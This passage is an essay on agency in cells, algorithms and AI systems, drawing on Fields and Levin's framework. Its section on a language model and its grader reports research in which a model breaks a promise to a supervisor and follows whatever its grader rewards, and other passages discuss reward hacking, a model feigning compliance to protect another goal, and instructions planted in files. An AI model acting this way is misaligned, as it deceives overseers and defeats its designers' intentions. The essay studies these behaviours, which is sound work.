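The cells go backwards and then recover if progress is measured by sortedness, but they move straight towards the goal if it is measured by the number of pairs in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers that number by exactly one, so on this measure the bubble and insertion rules never take a detour, however many cells are frozen. They resemble James's magnets more than his people. The frozen cells do change the route, as the rising scores show, but the choice of measure can make a system look competent when it isn't as easily as it can hide real competence.

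A second finding raises a similar doubt. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules, cells with the same rule tended to cluster during the sort, even though no cell could detect another's rule. In the mix of bubble and selection cells, the share of neighbours with matching rules peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control in which all the cells really followed one rule. This clustering may reflect a difference in speed rather than a hidden goal of the array. An array of selection cells needs fewer than half as many swaps as an array of bubble cells, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cells with the faster rule may simply arrive first, which would also produce clusters. They do not report breaking up a cluster to see whether it formed again.

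When Levin brought up these experiments on the podcast, Fields answered with his ideal test, whether a system can act on its environment "for its own future benefit". For the sorting algorithms, he said, "the environment is us". He did not elaborate, but people supply the numbers, run the program and use the sorted list, and nothing in the array benefits from being in order. Levin offered a better candidate, a system that constantly gives off a substance that repels it. In a dead end the substance builds up and drives the system out, so the system has marked its surroundings in a way that later helps it. Fields agreed that this was a good limit to push.

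### What prediction costs

The clearest example of a benefit to a physical system is energy. A cell that fails to find food stops working, while a sorting program receives the same electricity whether it sorts well or badly. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024) add energy use to the free energy principle in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*. They separate variational free energy, which measures how badly predictions fit, from thermodynamic free energy, the usable energy a system takes in as fuel. The two are connected because an input that matches a prediction doesn't force the system to make energy-intensive changes to its internal state. But a system can't save fuel by shutting out all input, because it would then take in no fuel.

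Landauer's principle sets the minimum cost of erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Fields and colleagues give the energy that a measuring process needs as

E = f(n) × β × kT

Here n is the number of bits the system reads from the boundary, f(n) is the number of bits it has to write or erase irreversibly to do so, and β measures inefficiency and is never less than ln 2. In the best case f(n) = n. For the decision tree discussed earlier, reading 8 bits requires writing or erasing 192, which takes at least 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Reading 16 bits requires writing or erasing 1,024, more than five times as many. Many of the protein switches in cells also use about ten times the theoretical minimum energy.

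Prediction and planning both increase the energy a system needs. A system can compare the present with the past only as far back as its memory reaches, and keeping a memory takes energy. Planning also requires it to represent several possible futures before acting on one. No system has enough energy to model everything that reaches its boundary, so it has to attend to some things and ignore others, and divide its energy between finding more fuel and everything else. Wasteful measurement also draws more energy from the environment and releases more heat into it, which disturbs whatever the system is trying to measure. Fields and colleagues see these trade-offs as a theoretical basis for the different ways organisms live, from plants to predators.

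At the minimum set by Landauer's principle, one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, so in practice inefficiency and the steep growth of f(n) limit a system long before that minimum does. For someone testing goals, it is more useful to know that a system may fail to return to a state because it is short of energy. Fields and Levin note that a stressed cell's search tends to deteriorate towards a random walk. An investigator who varied the obstacle but not the energy supply could mistake a system short of energy for one without the goal.

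### A language model and its grader

A recent experiment on language models uses the same logic of disturbance and comparison, although it is not based on Fields's work. When developers train these models by reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated grader that scores the outputs. This training might produce one model that pursues what its developers intended and another that pursues whatever the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, much as an undisturbed tadpole fits both accounts of how its face develops.

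In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities by changing what a model believes its grader wants. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI systems behave, so the models have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers use training rather than the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

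The documents had to describe two authorities. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership would want it to comply. Similarly, a model that shifts towards the grader's supposed preference might be treating that preference as a clue to what users want. This explanation no longer works if the documents attribute the opposite preference to the other authority.

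Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then cannot finish its task without it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

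Later versions may respond more strongly to any document about anyone's preferences. Tests with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, count against this explanation. The grader's influence on the model grew during training, but the balance between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The method also identified a model that outside researchers had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated.

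These results are good evidence that this training run made the model more sensitive to what it believed about its grader, but they come from a single run and mostly short tasks. The method needed much adjustment before it worked, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret. It also involves retraining the model, and Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly for side effects.

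### When several goals fit

Even a gap of 78 points is consistent with more than one goal. The late version of o3 may treat the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish these cases, and that some authority they did not test might influence the model more than the grader does. Whether such a model has any goals of its own is a separate question.

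The same problem affects the biological cases. A tadpole's organs might be moving toward a complete frog face, or each might be moving only until it has the right neighbours. Both hypotheses predict what happened to the scrambled tadpoles. Removing an organ might distinguish between them, but other candidates would remain. Outsiders cannot fully establish which internal standards a system uses, so according to Fields and Levin, the best an investigator can do is build a model in the investigator's own terms and keep it for as long as it accurately predicts how the system responds to new disturbances.

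That is enough for controlling a limb's regrowth. It is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to trust an AI system, because the rival goals may lead to different behavior only in the situations that are hardest to test. For example, a model that does what its grader rewards in order to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that goal.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose to look at internal mechanisms instead. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide because very different mechanisms can produce the same performance, and they object to views like that of Abel and colleagues, on which agency depends on an observer's frame of reference. Their scheme has three classes. A Class I system reacts to its input without memory. A Class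 II system has memory but follows a fixed rule. A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done:

T(next) = G(T(now), R(now))

T is the rule that turns inputs into outputs, R is the latest output, and G is the way the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues put a simple thermostat in Class I. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. They put an ordinary memristor in Class II and one that also adjusts its own sensitivity in Class III. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III does not prove that a system is an agent.

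This could screen out some false positives, but it doesn't identify goals. A model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to another goal could both be in Class III. The classes also depend on the observer more than Kagan and colleagues allow. G never changes in their equation, so counting a Class III system's adjustable rule as part of its memory makes it a Class II system with more memory. They make a similar choice when they treat the ordinary memristor's changing resistance as memory rather than as a change of rule.

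Researchers can learn more about a system's goals from internal evidence when they can disturb the mechanism as well as classify it. In an Anthropic study of its model Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from this representation during training, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This shows that the representation helped to produce the behaviour, which the model's outputs alone could not have established, but it does not show whether approval was an end or a means.

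## Judging whether a machine learning system is an agent

Fields's theory covers machines as well as cells, but he has made only a few direct remarks about where particular machines fall on the scale. He does not seem to have classified language models in any paper or talk.

Two of them come from *The Physics of Free Will*, an interview from around the time of his 2025 book. One, mentioned earlier, is that his laptop computes but does not maintain itself. The other is that AI is "a transition on the order of the transition to having language" and may change people about as much as language did. He is talking about tools here, and he recalls Einstein saying something to the effect that he was cleverer with a pencil. The comparison is about what people can do with AI and doesn't settle what AI systems are.

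On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast in June 2024, Bach said that a language model becomes "almost coherent" only after training on the entire internet. Fields replied that one could say the same of people, since most of us "are not coherent all the time".

In an earlier episode, the neuroscientist Mark Solms asked whether the way to confirm a theory of consciousness is to build something that feels. Fields thought it equally plausible to convince ourselves that "we've already done that in some sense". He was talking about experience rather than agency, and he did not say which machines he meant. The recording is undated but was probably made between June 2022 and March 2023. The speakers mention the recent publicity about LaMDA, a Google chatbot that an engineer called sentient in June 2022. They are also meeting for the first time, and Michael Levin's website lists a meeting of the same three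 in March 2023.

### Three systems compared

One has to apply the theory oneself to place a language model on the scale. The table compares a thermostat, a language model answering a single prompt, and the software-repair agent described earlier, with the boundary drawn around the whole deployment.

| | Thermostat | Model answering one prompt | Agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence** | Years, as a device | Seconds for the computation; the weights last longer | Months, through its notes and instructions |
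| **Action on the environment** | Switches a heater, which changes its next reading | Produces text, which has effects if someone uses it | Edits files, runs commands and reads the results |
| **Planning horizon** | None | The length of the answer | The length of the task, or longer if its notes carry a plan forward |
| **Energy and repair** | Its owner | The company that runs the model | The same company, although the agent may fix some of its own software |

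All three can pass Fields's yes-or-no test, but the single answer passes only for the few seconds it takes to compute. After that, only a file of weights remains, and on its own the file is about as much of an agent as a rock.

The three rank differently from row to row. A thermostat acts on the room and then senses the result. A model answering one prompt does this only in the limited sense that each token it writes becomes part of its next input. But the model can plan a paragraph, while the thermostat cannot plan.

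Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe organisms and machines by their "cognitive light cones", the size in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the local sugar concentration, while a person may work to stabilise food prices in the next century. A cone can be large in one dimension and small in the other. A honey bee navigates over long distances but does not look far ahead, and a software agent could change servers on another continent during a ten-minute task.

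How far ahead a software agent can usefully plan depends on whether it corrects its mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, warn that errors can accumulate when no person is checking. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors that it never corrects, will complete only about 36% of 50-step tasks without a mistake (0.98⁵⁰). An agent that runs tests and repairs what it broke shows competency in Fields and Levin's sense, and it can do much better.

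The three systems differ least in the last row. None of them obtains its own energy, and people replace the parts that wear out.

### Predicting text and staying in existence

Bach called the language model "a radically Fristonian machine" because it minimises prediction error. In the first stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens in a passage, and developers adjust its weights to make the actual token more probable. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual token. Surprise in the free energy principle has the same formula, which supports Bach's comparison. The penalty is 0.11 nats when p is 0.9 and 4.6 nats when p is 0.01.

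The difference is what happens after a bad prediction. For Fields, a system tests its predictions by acting, and the result is good or bad for the system itself: "maybe you cease to exist, or maybe some food appears". A bacterium that misjudges where the sugar is has less energy for its next attempt. A language model has no less energy after a loss of 4.6 nats, and its weights last as long as someone keeps the file, however good or bad its predictions are.

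Predicting accurately helps a model last, because companies keep models that work well. Fields and Levin could accept this as a way of surviving, since they make a similar point about domestic animals. But the model's survival depends on people's choices, and a company may retire an accurate model because another is cheaper to run.

The first stage of training also gives the model no reason to influence its input, since its answers do not affect which passage comes next. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, imagines a next-token predictor that did have such influence. It might seize resources to ensure it received only easily predictable text, or edit the memory that stored its error score. In a footnote, Kiefer calls this active inference. Such a machine would fit Bach's description better than today's language models do. Bach added that individual organisms pursue more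 concrete things than low prediction error.

### Needs of its own

Some of Fields's collaborators think that current machines lack a stake in what happens to them. In the conversation with Solms, Levin says that people want a being they bond with to share their struggle to exist, including having had to work out where it ends and the world begins. That excludes "a modern robot or AI where your energy needs are met". Levin objects to how engineers make AI now, but he expects that people will eventually stop caring what a companion is made of and ask what it has been through and what they can count on it to do.

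Solms was already trying to build an artificial agent with needs. It lives in a simulated world where it has to breathe, find energy, and rest to repair damage from bumping into things. It has to track each need separately, because having plenty of energy doesn't make up for a lack of oxygen. The needs also compete. The agent runs out of oxygen quickly, so it must keep returning to places that have it while heading for a more distant energy supply, and it cannot look for energy while it rests. Once it has mastered this world, the researchers move the energy and distribute the oxygen unevenly. They also add a hill from which the agent can tell which of two arrangements it is in, so that it can learn when exploring is worth the delay.

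Solms believes that an agent has feelings if it monitors its needs in this way, along with its confidence in its current plan. He grants that no behaviour could prove this. He proposes putting people into a virtual-reality version of the same world and checking whether they report feeling better or worse when the theory predicts they should. That would test the theory's predictions about people, but it could not show that the program feels anything.

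Researchers can learn more about agency from the design, because they can measure how the system handles a conflict between goals. Whether anything is at stake for the system depends on whether its boundary is drawn around the simulated agent or the computer running it, and Fields's theory allows both. The simulated agent survives in its simulated world only if it acts well, while the computer draws power however the agent acts.

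According to Solms, Friston was by then "no longer shying away" from talk of sentient machines that engineers could build. In a comment on Friston's interview for Brains' *AI and Agency* series, Wolfgang Stegemann says Friston envisages artificial agents with curiosity and genuine agency. Stegemann objects that the free energy principle presupposes preferences without explaining how they arise. The principle explains why anything that lasts must behave as if it preferred to last, but it doesn't explain why a program should need air. The objection is therefore fair to raise about Solms's agent, whose designers chose its three needs.

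Kiefer also builds on the free energy principle but sets a much stricter condition, which is that only living agents use entropy to generate their actions. Entropy here measures how varied a system's states are. Kiefer discusses a quantity called empowerment, which combines variety with control:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

A is the system's action, S is the state that follows, and H is entropy. Suppose a system uses four actions equally often and each always leads to a different state. Then H(S) is 2 bits, H(S|A) is 0, and empowerment is 2 bits. If the four states occur at random whatever the system does, H(S|A) is also 2 bits and empowerment is 0.

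A program could maximise this quantity, but Kiefer thinks the hardware matters too. In an organism, random fluctuations in small parts contribute to what the whole does. A digital computer works only if it suppresses them, so that each transistor gives a definite 0 or 1. Kiefer contrasts a fire, which spreads by its own heat, with a sign made of flaming letters, which would carry the same message if the letters were made of anything else that glowed. On this view, there may be no coherent agent at the scale where people credit AI with intelligence.

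Fields suggests the opposite in his remarks to Bach. He says that for an informational structure, staying consistent "just is being an error correcting code", so suppressing noise is part of persisting. Kiefer also argues that a lack of real motivation predicts reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. But a badly specified reward is enough to explain this, and Kiefer notes that people do something similar with addictive drugs.

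Kiefer gives the example of replacing a computer's software random-number generator with a source of physical noise, which would be a first step towards the right kind of hardware. But a language model that used that noise to choose its words would produce text that looked the same, so any evidence that the change had brought it closer to having motives would have to come from somewhere other than its output.

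### The case against machine agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms only imitate agency. Organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them a goal, to stay alive, that nobody assigned to them. People supply an algorithm's instructions, objective and data, so it "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". Jaeger adds that computers keep software and hardware separate, while organisms integrate them. Organisms also live in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, whereas everything in an algorithm's "small world" is already well defined.

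Barandiaran and Almendros set out three conditions that a system must meet to be an autonomous agent:

- individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself;
- normativity: what it needs in order to survive determines what is good or bad for it;
- interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its own interaction with the environment.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. A hospital patient may benefit from a nurse's care without being its source, so the patient fails the third condition. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A prompt starts the model, but with tools and memory the model can change the circumstances that determine what it does next.

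Fields could accept most of these facts, and nobody disputes that people build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves accept that language models comfortably count as agents on the older view of the mind as computation. To this extent, the disagreement is about where to set the threshold for calling something an agent. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, would use "agentic" for AI that gives an impression of agency and "agential" for systems that produce themselves. This avoids some confusion, but it puts a simple chatbot and a highly competent software agent in the same category.

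Other parts of the case are factual, and the evidence contradicts some of them. Jaeger writes that there are "no double-entendres" in a purely syntactic system and that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity or common sense. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models explain jokes and have passed common-sense tests designed to be hard for them. Jaeger could call this mimicry too, but then the theory would no longer predict what machines can't do.

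Barandiaran and Almendros have a similar problem. They support the normativity condition by saying that models never detect a mistake unless prompted, but they also describe newer reasoning models with built-in planning and self-evaluation. The condition itself still holds, because an arithmetic error poses no danger to a model, even one that can correct it.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise the factual objection that matters most for Fields, because his definition requires an agent to persist. They argue that language-model agents lack a stable identity for four reasons: the underlying model keeps no record between calls, its outputs vary at random, small changes in wording can alter them greatly, and it receives everything as text. Two agents may share a model and part of a memory store, and a single agent may switch between stores, so it can be unclear how many agents there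 are or whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. Perrier and Bennett hold that memory and tools reduce these problems but cannot eliminate them.

The first reason applies to the model but much less to the deployment, whose boundary encloses the notes. Randomness is not decisive either, and Kiefer treats inner randomness as a mark of life. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because if rephrasing a request can turn a careful agent into a reckless one, a disturbance test may find no stable goal. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring it before, during and after deployment. They also conjecture that versatile systems must be unstable.

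### The frame problem

Jaeger's point about ill-defined problems is related to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of working out what an action changes and what it leaves the same. Someone who moves a cup assumes without thinking that the walls stay the same colour. A machine that had to check every fact about the world after every action would never finish.

Fields and the philosopher Eric Dietrich have argued that the problem is undecidable in an open-ended environment, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. They link it to the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. Suppose a software agent starts a program that deletes a file if it finishes and otherwise leaves the file alone. To know whether its action leaves the file unchanged, the agent has to know whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that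 no method can determine this for every program.

The result rules out only a general method, so easy cases can still be answered. It applies to both people and machines, and both have to rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work. This weakens the frame problem as an argument that only organisms can cope with a large world, because organisms have no general solution either. Organisms' heuristics may still be better than a machine's in some settings, which researchers can test.

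Fields makes a similar point about distinguishing one's own actions from outside events. When Levin remarked on the podcast that a living thing benefits from knowing whether it caused an event or is "being hacked", Fields called people's way of deciding this "a heuristic solution to an undecidable problem". Language-model agents face a version of this problem whenever they read a file, because it may contain either their own notes or instructions that someone else planted.

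### What agency implies for safety

Even thermostats are agents in Fields's sense, so calling a system an agent gives almost no information about how dangerous it is, and denying that it is one is no reason to think it safe. Kiefer thinks today's AI is unlikely to develop into successful schemers, because it lacks lifelike motivation, but also expects reward hacking to become more pronounced as systems become more capable. A program that deletes a company's records to improve its score does the same damage whether or not it wants anything. The risk depends on what the system can reach, how competent it is, and what it does when circumstances change.

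The theory does matter for safety testing. If the system under test is the whole deployment, replacing its model, notes or tools may change its goals or competence, so earlier results may no longer apply. Testers would have to repeat the tests or show that the change makes no difference.

Moral status is a separate question, because Fields's definition does not mention experience. Conflicting needs, like those of Solms's agent, give researchers a more specific reason to look for feelings than agency alone does. Fields doubts that argument will persuade people that a machine has feelings, and suspects that the change in opinion will be "generational, not argumentative". Kiefer worries about the opposite mistake, because if advanced AI systems replaced people and turned out to value nothing, the result would be a disaster for life, however intelligent the systems seemed.

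Knowing that a system is an agent also doesn't tell us whose goals it serves. Jaeger is right that people supply an algorithm's objective, but in reward hacking a system does what that objective rewards and still defeats its designers' intentions. A software agent may also have to satisfy a user, an operator and a grader with different requirements, and only tests like those of Højmark and colleagues can show which of them it favours.

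Sometimes the relevant system includes a person. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that people who work closely with language models can take on a new form of agency, which they call "midtended", in which the model helps form the person's intentions as well as carry them out. This fits Fields's comparison of AI with language. If a programmer routinely accepts the plans a model suggests, an investigator could draw the boundary around both and ask whether the pair still pursues what the programmer originally wanted.
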